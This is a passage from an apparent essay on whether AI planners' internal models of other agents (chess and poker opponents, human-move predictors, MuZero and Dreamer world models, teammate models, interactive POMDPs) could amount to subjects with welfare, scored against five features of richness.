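Under the theory of value equivalence, a planner that becomes more capable by pursuing more goals in more situations has to get more values right, which rules out more of the simple models. Yudkowsky could say that this pushes planners towards the detailed models he fears. But even a perfect model has to be accurate only about what its descriptions of situations include. If they include only positions and speeds, the model has to give the right probabilities for where people will walk, but it can do so without representing how they feel. It is also unclear how close a real planner would come to the limit at which only one model is possible. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which is about recovering an agent's internal world model from its values, policy and rewards, does not assume sets of policies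 and functions broad enough to reach that limit.

Whether a modelled agent is someone in its own right would remain open even if planners' models were very rich and functionalism were true. Searle considers a version of his Chinese room story in which the man memorises all the rules and leaves the room. Some defenders of AI say that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the system is only part of the man, so if he doesn't understand, it can't either. This inference is not valid in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a hotel guest speaks Portuguese though the hotel does not. Bostrom and Shulman's example of a method actor who feels fine while the character inside suffers depends on the same possibility.

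An imagined agent would be a separate subject only if something made its states its own rather than the planner's. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that certain computational features are enough for consciousness and will exist in AI systems in the near future. One of their examples is a global workspace, a shared store that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. A planner might use a single workspace to consider each imagined pedestrian in turn. Any resulting experience might then belong to the planner, making it the only subject. If each pedestrian had its own workspace, the case for separate subjects would be stronger. For the planner that compares 1,000 plans a second, the number of possible subjects in an hour could be one or 3.6 million.

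## Opponents in game-playing search

A strong chess program considers an enormous number of replies to its moves, but it usually has no model of the person it is playing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports matches in which the program Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second. Roughly half the moves leading to those positions were the opponent's, and Stockfish worked them out the same way as its own.

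### Minimax

The classic method is minimax. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each final position by how good it is for the program, and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The method therefore assumes "optimal play by both sides" (*Minibal*, 2026).

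Suppose the program has two moves. After move A, one reply leaves the program at +3 and the other at −5. After move B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it values A at −5 and B at 0, and the program plays B.

The opponent in this calculation is the program's own evaluation with the sign reversed. From the other side of the board, the replies to A are worth −3 and +5. The opponent takes +5, which the program counts as −5. Many chess programs use one routine for both players and flip the sign at every turn. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says, "In minimax we play against ourselves". The imagined opponent therefore shares the program's mistakes. If the program overrates knights, its imagined opponent will tend to avoid giving one up, even in an exchange that a real opponent would gladly make.

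Most programs also skip many of the opponent's possible moves. Once the program has found that B guarantees at least 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, without checking the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, skips only positions that cannot change the program's decision. With ten moves available at each of six turns, there are a million final positions, and by the formula in *Learning to Play*, a search that always tries the best move first needs to evaluate only 1,999 of them.

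B is the safe choice, since the program can't end up below 0. But suppose the opponent is a human who finds the strong reply to A only 10% of the time. Then A is worth

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2,

while B is worth at most 1, so the program should play A. If the human finds the strong reply with probability *q*, A is worth 3 − 8*q*. Even against someone who always answers B correctly, A is the better move as long as *q* is below 37.5%. A model of this particular human changes the choice, although all it adds is one number for each reply.

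### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible moves through many short simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, follow moves down the tree. The search prefers moves that have done well so far, that the neural network considers likely, or that it has seldom tried.
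2. *Expand.* On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. *Evaluate.* Older programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. AlphaZero's network estimates the result directly, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
4. *Back up.* Include this estimate in the average for every position along the path.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move and favoured the moves that they had visited most.

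Averaging makes the opponent look fallible at first. In the two-move example, if the first ten simulations of A divide evenly between the replies, the average is −1. The search then finds that one reply is much better for the opponent and tries it more often. Once 90 out of 100 simulations have used that reply, the average is −4.2. *Learning to Play* cites a proof that, with the most common selection rule, the average converges to the minimax value, here −5. The simulated opponent misses the best reply half the time early on, as a weak human player might, but only because the search is unfinished.

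Silver and colleagues describe each AlphaZero search as a series of "simulated games of self-play". One network evaluates positions for both players, and the program turns the board to face whoever is about to move. The network's inputs include the pieces, the colour to move and a few facts required by the rules, such as castling rights, but nothing about who the opponent is. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while searching only 80,000 positions a second.

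AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, running 800 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 80 moves, it ran nearly 3 trillion simulations in total. The opponent in each simulation consists of the network's move probabilities and position estimates for the other side of the board. If it were somebody, the number of simulations would matter a great deal.

### Hidden cards

Chess players can both see the whole board, but a poker opponent's actions depend on cards that the planner can't see and on what the opponent thinks the planner is holding. Each player in Texas hold'em has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands (52 × 51 ÷ 2). Players describe an opponent by a range, which gives a probability for each of these hands.

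Every bet an opponent makes changes the range of hands they are likely to hold. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand 10% of the time, and raises with 80% of strong hands but 20% of weak ones. They then raise with a strong hand in 8% of all cases and with a weak hand in 18%. After a raise, the chance that they have a strong hand is therefore 8 ÷ 26, or about 31%.

The opponent can make the same inference about the planner. If the planner bets only when it has the best possible hand, good opponents will fold whenever it bets, so it also has to bet with some other hands. Pluribus, a poker program by Brown and Sandholm (2019), tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold. It works out a strategy for all those hands together, then looks up what to do with its actual cards.

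Chess-style search fails in such games, and Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to explain why. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and searches one move ahead, assuming the second player will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of 0, so the search may settle on always playing rock. An opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every round. The value of 0 was correct only for an opponent with a fixed strategy, but a real opponent can respond to the first player's whole strategy.

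*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin et al., 2020) introduces ReBeL, which solves this by searching over what the players believe. In a simple example, two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, which takes 52 × 3 = 156 numbers. The referee then checks the player's real card and picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for that card.

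Everyone hears the announcements, so everyone can work out how likely each player is to hold each card. These 104 probabilities and the public actions form a public belief state. No player now has private information, so a program can search through belief states much as a chess program searches through positions. Brown and colleagues point out that the two games are strategically identical if the players know each other's strategies.

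ReBeL learned the value of belief states by playing against itself. A version trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, because most random beliefs never come up in play. In two-player hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the world's best players of that format, over 7,500 hands. It won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet), and the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.069.

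A human opponent doesn't announce a strategy. ReBeL calculates its own strategy by improving it gradually over many rounds. During a real game, it picks one of these rounds at random and assumes that everyone is playing the strategies from that round. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network, this approximates a Nash equilibrium on average, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has a built-in advantage, someone who plays such a strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. ReBeL therefore doesn't need information about how Dong Kim in particular likes to play.

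Searching over beliefs takes a great deal of computation when there are more players. Pluribus, which plays six-player hold'em, uses a method that needs less. It first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself for eight days. This cost about $144 in cloud computing. During a game, it looks ahead a limited number of moves from the current situation. At that limit, each player may choose one of four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising.

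This choice prevents the rock-paper-scissors mistake. If Pluribus's plan works only against opponents who stick to the blueprint, the imagined opponents can switch to a continuation that beats it, so the search has to find a more balanced plan. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced the method for two players and proved that, with enough continuations to choose from, the result is part of a Nash equilibrium, but there is no such proof for six players.

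Pluribus nevertheless won when Brown and Sandholm had it play 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Facebook AI translates this into about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

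Every imagined opponent has the same four continuations, including a timid one that favours folding and an aggressive one that favours raising. The search picks whichever serves that player best against Pluribus's plan, not whichever fits the player's personality. Pluribus never adapted to the people at the table. For example, it made no use of Chris Ferguson's tendency to fold in difficult situations that he didn't recognise.

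### Predicting human moves

To take advantage of the human who misses the strong reply to A, a planner needs to know how likely people are to miss it. Maia, a chess network from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), supplies these probabilities. Its design is based on AlphaZero's, but it was trained to predict the next move a human made. Each of its nine versions was trained on players of a different strength, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, was right 46% of the time, which no ordinary chess engine exceeded at any level of human skill.

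Later networks are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with one network, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a rival called Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. Maia-3 and Allie also receive earlier moves from the game, which can reveal a plan that the current position doesn't show.

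These percentages count only the network's first guess. The probabilities matter more for choosing between A and B. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a human-like chess model with written language, also measures the probability the model gave to the move the human played.

Newer models of human play also include time pressure. The model in *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) takes into account the last 20 moves and the state of the clock. Maia-3's training and main test both left out positions after a player's clock had first fallen below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) included such positions in a test of 1.49 million positions, using a model that takes time information as an input. The model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points in the most severe time trouble. Shuffling the model's time information removed 4.3 of those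 4.92 points, so most of that advantage came from the clock.

A network can do this without reasoning as a player would. Maia computes its probabilities in a single pass over the position, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. When Maia's designers added a tree search, its predictions got worse, probably because search corrects the mistakes Maia has to predict. A search designed for predicting moves raised Allie's accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. A single pass through a network might still include some looking ahead, and Monroe and colleagues mention evidence of learned planning inside a related chess network.

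This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's premise that the most accurate way to predict a person is to simulate that person's thinking in detail. In chess, the best predictors make one quick pass, and explicit deliberation adds little or nothing. But the evidence is limited, because the test games were fast ones, in which people often move on instinct, and because a chess engine's search is a poor imitation of human thought. An accuracy of 57% may also be far below the highest achievable, which is what the premise concerns.

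### What a simulated novice leaves out

Beginners often blunder because they haven't noticed a threat. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Maia-2 also fails to detect the threat when it imitates a beginner. The test used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but plays the best move when set to a high one.

They trained probes, simple predictors that read information off a network's internal activity, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed between the novice and expert settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others.

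Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of this improvement remained when they trained the layer using only the highest rating setting and then applied it to the lower ones, which suggests that most of it did not come from training on correct answers for beginners' positions.

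Maia-2 therefore seems to simulate a novice's blunder while having the information that a real novice lacks. It represents the threat but, at a low rating, gives it less influence on the move. It could in principle also contain a separate record of what the novice has noticed, which these probes weren't designed to find. But imitating a person's mistakes well is weak evidence that a model represents that person's point of view.

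### Scoring the opponents

The opponents differ on the five features of richness as follows:

| Feature | Chess search (minimax, AlphaZero) | Poker search (ReBeL, Pluribus) | Human-move predictors (Maia and successors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of its own | No, only the shared board | Yes, a range of hands | Yes, a rating and sometimes a clock |
| Reacts to the planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs of its own | No | Yes, about cards | None found |
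| Deliberates about goals | Yes, with the planner's goal reversed | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Lasting good or bad states | No | No | No |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Some of these scores are generous. The chess opponent counts as deliberating because the search compares its options and chooses the best one for it, but its only goal is to make the planner lose. The poker opponent has beliefs about the planner's cards, but it can't be wrong about how the planner plays, because the program calculates those beliefs from its own strategy. Its beliefs are also only about cards, whereas Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, has to predict what other players intend.

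The fifth feature is the hardest to judge in poker. Both programs can use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that keeps a running total for each action a player could have taken. The total grows when the action would have earned more than the player's current strategy, and the player then chooses that action more often. Poker researchers call this total "regret", and it carries over from one round of the calculation to the next. Like the spreadsheet's "disappointment" column, it is only a number with an emotional name, so it doesn't count here as a state that is bad for the opponent.

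The poker opponents score twice as high as Maia-3's simulated humans, even though Maia-3 plays far more like a person. Poker programs have to represent an opponent's hidden cards and beliefs because the best bet depends on them. Maia-3 only has to predict the next move, which it can do from the board, the recent moves and two ratings.

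## Other agents inside MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero has the rules of chess built in, so its search always gets the correct board after an imagined move. Its successor MuZero, also from DeepMind, has to learn what each move does. This lets it also play video games, where it learns from experience how enemies behave. The Dreamer family, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, learns to predict what it will see and then practises inside its own predictions. The standard versions of both systems have no component for other agents. They represent a video-game ghost or a Go opponent only as regularities in the latent state, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom networks do with monsters.

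### MuZero's three networks

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero plans with three neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards or the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a latent state.
- The dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward.
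- The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value, which estimates the rewards still to come.

MuZero simulates ten moves ahead by running the representation network once and the dynamics network ten times. It never generates the resulting boards or screens.

For training, MuZero picks a moment from a recorded game and feeds the dynamics network the five actions that followed. At each step, it compares its predicted reward, value and policy with targets. The reward target is the recorded reward. The value target is the final result in a board game or, in an Atari game, the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what came after them. The policy target is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total error.

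MuZero's training error does not compare the latent state with the true situation, so the two need not match. This makes MuZero an attempt at value equivalence, and it is the best-known one.

Suppose a ghost in Ms. Pacman catches the player four steps after the recorded moment. The networks can better predict the loss of a life if the latent state depends on the ghost's position and direction. But training doesn't require them to store this information in one place or separately from the maze layout.

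In Go, MuZero's search does include the opponent's turns. The dynamics network takes moves for Black and White alternately, and the prediction network gives move probabilities for whichever side is to play. As in AlphaZero, the opponent is the program's own policy, so it has the same two of the five features of richness.

MuZero's search tree for Ms. Pacman contains only the player's actions, and the dynamics network moves the ghosts as a side effect of each one. This network is deterministic, so each sequence of player actions leads to exactly one imagined future, and the tree has no separate branches for a ghost turning left or right at a junction. The ghost has one feature of an agent, which is that it reacts to the player, but it has no state separate from the rest of the maze.

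These representations are enough for very strong play. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers.

### Drawing the imagined board

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states by adding a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a board or screen. They trained one model each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder together with the other networks, which encouraged those networks to keep information useful for reconstructing the board or screen, so an ordinary MuZero might keep less of it.

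The decoder drew Go and Gomoku stones accurately in familiar positions, but it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. In positions from the start of training, which the finished system rarely reaches, it misplaced some stones and left out some ghosts.

The pictures also got worse as the dynamics network ran for more steps. The board game pictures were still good after a few steps but blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, especially after five steps, the longest sequence used in training. Small moving objects such as ghosts were drawn worst.

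When an object is missing from a decoded image, the latent state may still contain information about it. The Breakout decoder couldn't draw the ball even with no imagined steps, yet this version of MuZero still averaged about 359 points in a game that depends on hitting the ball. It probably had some information about the ball in a form the decoder couldn't use. The latent state could also contain information about a ghost that the decoder fails to draw.

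MuZero uses the same networks for both players, but in the board games its model predicted the first player's (Black's) moves slightly better than the second player's (White's), so the errors rose and fell from one move to the next.

The imagined players can also keep playing after the game is over, because MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the start of a search and doesn't stop when an imagined game ends. In one Gomoku search, Black won, and then White completed a row of five too. MuZero's estimate still correctly favoured Black. In 500 test games, such estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

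MuZero can play well with these flawed predictions partly because its search averages many of them. If four estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, their average is exactly right. Guei and colleagues found that errors cancelled in this way in Go, where averaging over several steps greatly reduced the error. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2.

Averaging cannot remove errors that are all in the same direction. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where MuZero already had a near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up. Searching further ahead in Ms. Pacman meant relying more on a model that already blurred the ghosts.

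### When an opponent does something unusual

A model can be accurate about what usually happens but unreliable about everything else. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 MuZero agents trained on Breakout, Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. The paper compared the total reward that the model predicted for a given series of actions with the true total.

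The error was close to zero for very short action sequences and grew with length, even for the policy that had gathered the training data. The team then ranked every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later.

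In another test, the search gave every action an equal chance instead of favouring the ones MuZero usually takes. It also estimated values from random play inside the learned model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. MuZero's normal preference for familiar actions therefore saves time and also keeps the search where the model is most accurate.

None of these three games contains another agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about opponents. But the evidence should carry over to board games, where the same networks handle both players' moves. If MuZero would almost never play a certain move itself, its model has had little training in predicting what follows when an opponent plays it.

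The search may not consider such a move at all. At each position in the tree, MuZero follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the prediction network assigns to it, *N* is the number of simulations that have already continued from this position, and *n* is the number of those simulations that chose this move. The value of *c* starts at 1.25 and rises slowly.

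Suppose an opponent's usual reply has a probability of 99% and a surprising reply has a probability of 1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual reply is worth 0.5 to the opponent, and the surprising reply starts at 0 because it is untried. By this formula, the search first tries the surprising reply after about 1,600 simulations through the position. MuZero runs only 800 simulations per search in board games. If the surprising reply had a probability of 5%, the search would try it after about 100 simulations.

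MuZero is therefore poorly prepared for an opponent who plays unusual moves. Its search rarely includes those moves, and its predictions of what follows them are less reliable. When the real opponent plays one, MuZero starts a new search from the real board, so errors from the old search don't carry over. It may still represent an unfamiliar board badly, as the misplaced stones in early-training positions suggest. AlphaZero's search also rarely explores improbable moves, but its built-in rules give the correct board after any move it does explore.

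MuZero learns that ghosts chase the player just as it learns that balls bounce off walls. If somebody reprogrammed the ghosts to run away, MuZero would probably keep predicting a chase until it had trained on the new behaviour.

### Dreamer's latent imagination

Dreamer also plans with a latent state, but its world model has to reproduce what it sees. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state has two parts. The first, *h*, is a memory of what has happened so far. The second, *z*, describes the present moment, and the model draws it at random from a set of probabilities. One step works like this:

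1. A sequence model calculates the new memory from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the last action.
2. If a real image is available, an encoder uses it together with the memory to produce *z*.
3. During imagination there is no image, so a dynamics predictor has to produce *z* from the memory alone.
4. Other networks use *h* and *z* to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

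Training combines three losses. The prediction loss penalises errors in the image, the reward and the continuation signal. The dynamics loss trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, which, unlike the predictor, receives the real image. The representation loss has a tenth of the weight and pushes the encoder towards descriptions that the predictor could have produced. The dynamics and representation losses have no effect when the predictor and encoder differ by less than about 1.44 bits. Without this cutoff, the model could make its predictions easy by leaving out most of what happens.

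When a monster steps behind a wall, Dreamer's memory can still carry information about it. The dynamics predictor might give a 70% chance that the monster reappears on the left and a 30% chance that it stays hidden, so it may attack in one rollout and not in another. MuZero's model is deterministic, so it can't produce different outcomes from the same state and actions. Dreamer's training also favors representing a visible monster that never affects the score, because omitting it would make the reconstructed image less accurate. This applies to the monster's appearance and movements, but to its motive only if the motive helps predict them.

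Dreamer trains by imagining 16 steps ahead from a real moment. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it uses the actor's choice without looking ahead. It therefore generates imagined monsters only in training rollouts, which end when the agent stops learning.

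The way a model handles chance can affect how it imagines an enemy. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) used a game where an agent must escape three predators. Each nearby predator switches at random between chasing the agent and moving to cut it off. Wong gave Dreamer a latent state that followed a bell curve, which has a single peak. If a predator will go one metre left or one metre right, the centre of the curve is straight ahead, where the predator never goes. Agents trained with this model tended to freeze briefly when predators changed strategy.

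Wong's alternative carries two samples of the latent state forward in parallel, so that one can follow the chase and the other the interception. It scored −8.79 on average, where 0 is perfect, compared with −9.21 for the best single-sample version, and had 28% less variance. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference in scores is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, although the two-sample version did better in four runs out of five. DreamerV3 normally represents *z* as a choice among distinct categories, which already allows for separate possibilities.

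### Monsters in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 has a much larger world model, with 2 billion parameters. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it in three phases, using 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). In the first phase, one network learned to compress the video, and a second learned to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the second phase, the second network also learned to predict rewards and imitate the players. In the third, the policy improved by practicing in imagined rollouts, without access to the game.

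The frame predictor learns by removing noise added to its training frames. To imagine a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over several passes. Similar systems commonly need 64 or more passes per frame. Dreamer 4 also learns to combine several small passes into one, a method called shortcut forcing, and needs only four, so it can run at the speed of the real game on a single graphics processor.

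In the real game, the trained agent found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, a task that takes experienced human players about 20 minutes. It was the first agent to do so without practising in the game. People also played Minecraft inside the world model and could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 accurately generates interactions such as fighting monsters.

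The world model takes in only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If the player wounds one of these monsters, looks away for ten seconds and turns back, the model no longer has any frame that shows the monster or its wound. It might generate a healthy monster, or none.

The design also limits what an imagined monster can react to. The network receives information about the player's current task, but the part that predicts the world does not. The monster can respond when the player raises a sword, but it can respond to the player's goal of finding diamonds only through the actions that goal produces. Like the ghost in Ms. Pacman, it has one of the five features.

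### Adding a model of teammates

Other agents are harder to model when they are learning too. A teammate who waited last week may attack this week, and a world model that treats the teammate as part of the environment will be out of date. One solution is to predict teammates' actions separately. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) describes a system that does this, called MATWM, which trains its agents much as DreamerV3 does.

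Each agent in MATWM trains alone in its own imagined world. A teammate predictor uses the agent's history of latent states to predict the probability of every action each teammate could take next. The agent uses these probabilities to choose its action.

However, the predicted actions do not control the imagined teammates, because the world model predicts the next situation from the latent states and the practising agent's own actions. It models all other agents as part of the environment, like the enemies in an Atari game. A teammate is therefore represented twice, once in the latent state and once as a list of action probabilities. Training on the same real games should keep the two roughly consistent, but they can still disagree in a particular rollout. For example, the predictor could give a high probability to an attack while the imagined scene shows a retreat.

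Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on StarCraft battles, cooperative games from the PettingZoo collection, and Melting Pot, a set of games about social situations. They also trained a version without the teammate predictor. The table gives median results over four runs, as the percentage of battles won for StarCraft and as rewards for the other games.

| Game | With predictor | Without |
|---|---|---|
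| StarCraft, 3m | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| StarCraft, so_many_baneling | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| Cooperative Pong (PettingZoo) | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Pistonball (PettingZoo) | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Externality Mushrooms (Melting Pot) | 146.8 | 130.0 |
| Pure Coordination (Melting Pot) | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The predictor helped most in the two StarCraft battles that needed close coordination among many units. It didn't help in Cooperative Pong, where players mainly have to follow the ball. This fits the view that a planner benefits from modelling other agents only as far as its decisions depend on what they do.

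QMIX, an older method with no world model or teammate predictor, won 60% of the 8m battles after the same amount of play. The battle can therefore be won without a predictor, and the zero on 8m shows only how heavily MATWM depends on its own.

The predicted teammate reacts to the planner, because the latent history reflects the planner's actions. It has no state of its own, because the predictor uses the planner's observations, not the teammate's. It therefore has only one feature, the same as Dreamer 4's monster, even though it has a dedicated network.

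*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes splitting Dreamer's latent state *z* into an environment part and a teammate part. A "theory of mind" network uses the teammate part to predict the probability of each action the teammate might take next. The actor and critic also receive the teammate part, so the agent can practise with many imagined partners by sampling different values for it.

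The training target for the teammate part is only the teammate's next action, although the paper describes this part as a code for the teammate's character, intent and likely actions. The code will capture an intention if that improves the prediction, but a simple habit such as "usually turns left" may predict the action just as well. The image decoder uses only the environment part, so that part would encode the teammate's visible body, while the teammate code would encode its behaviour.

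Leroy-Stone reports no experiments. Its proposed tests include simple particle worlds, Melting Pot, and the cooking game Overcooked with partners the agent hasn't met before. If the design worked as described, the teammate would have its own state and react to the planner. Despite the label "theory of mind", nothing in the design represents what the teammate believes.

### NashDreamer

Treating another player's habits as part of the environment is riskier in a competitive game. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) calls this mistake "policy-physics entanglement" and demonstrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving paper counts double. Rock then loses 2 points to paper and wins 1 from scissors.

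Suppose the opponent plays paper 60% of the time, scissors 30% and rock 10%. Rock is worth

0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.9.

A model that never receives the opponent's choice may learn that rock loses 0.9 points, as though this were a rule of the game. If the opponent switches to 60% scissors and 30% paper, rock is worth 0 and what the model learned is wrong. In the experiment, a model that received both players' choices learned the payoffs perfectly, while a model that received only one player's choices became less accurate than it was before training.

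NashDreamer trains one central world model on both players' actions and gives each player a separate network that summarises only what that player has seen and done. During an imagined game, the central model generates an observation for each player, each network updates its player's summary, and each player's policy chooses an action from that summary. The imagined opponent cannot use the planner's hidden cards because they never enter the opponent's summary.

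Separating the rules from the players' habits should also help with unusual moves. A complete model of rock-paper-scissors needs only nine examples, one for each pair of choices, and then it applies to any opponent. In larger games, the training data still has to include enough unusual moves. NashDreamer can gather data with policies that explore widely and then train with better policies in imagination.

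The tests covered five games: two sizes of the bidding card game Goofspiel, a tiny form of poker called Leduc, a small version of Battleship, and noughts and crosses with hidden marks. The main measure was how much the two players could gain in total if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy. This total is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

In hidden noughts and crosses, NashDreamer needed about a quarter as many real moves to match the final result of the same learning method without a world model. In the larger Goofspiel, the players could still gain an estimated 0.168 with the world model, compared with 0.356 without it. In Battleship, one learning method improved from 1.022 to 0.817 with the world model, while the other ended slightly worse, at 1.169 instead of 1.155.

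With its standard settings, NashDreamer did worse in Leduc poker than learning without a world model, because its model could not properly distinguish between different deals. Reducing the weights on two of the losses recovered most of the performance, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same private card, so an imagined opponent may be playing an impossible hand. Holeček and Lisý prove that Dreamer's losses can favour a model that fails to distinguish chance outcomes when there are many of them.

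NashDreamer's opponent has its own state and reacts to the planner. It also has private information, which gives it a third feature if that counts as a simple form of belief. Unlike ReBeL's public belief states, the summary does not include an explicit probability for each card the planner might hold, although the policy may have learned to act on such estimates. The opponent's goal is to win, but during a rollout it takes the action its policy supplies without comparing alternatives. The predicted strategy is also one that would be hard for anyone to beat, and it may be nothing like the strategy of the person the planner is actually playing.

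## Planners that model beliefs and intentions explicitly

Psychologists use a short puppet story, called a false-belief test, to check whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" is predicting Sally's behaviour from where the marble is, not from where she thinks it is.

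Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, some systems have a designated place to store Sally's belief separately from the marble's real position, because their designers wanted the imagined agents to have beliefs or intentions.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A planner that can't observe everything can keep a probability for each possible situation and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and the set of probabilities a belief. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended the method to planners that share their world with other agents. In its interactive POMDP, the planner's belief covers both the physical world and which model best describes each of them.

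One example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening costs 1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the left, the tiger is behind the left-hand door with about 97% probability, and opening the right-hand door earns an average of about 6.7 points.

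In the two-player version, both players face the same doors. Whenever either player opens one, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. The planner therefore needs to predict whether the other player is about to open a door, which depends on how confident that player is about the tiger's location.

Suppose the planner knows that the other player started with no idea where the tiger was. Both players listen, and the planner hears a growl from the left. It can't tell what the other player heard, so it has to consider four cases:

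| Tiger | Growl the other player heard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75% |

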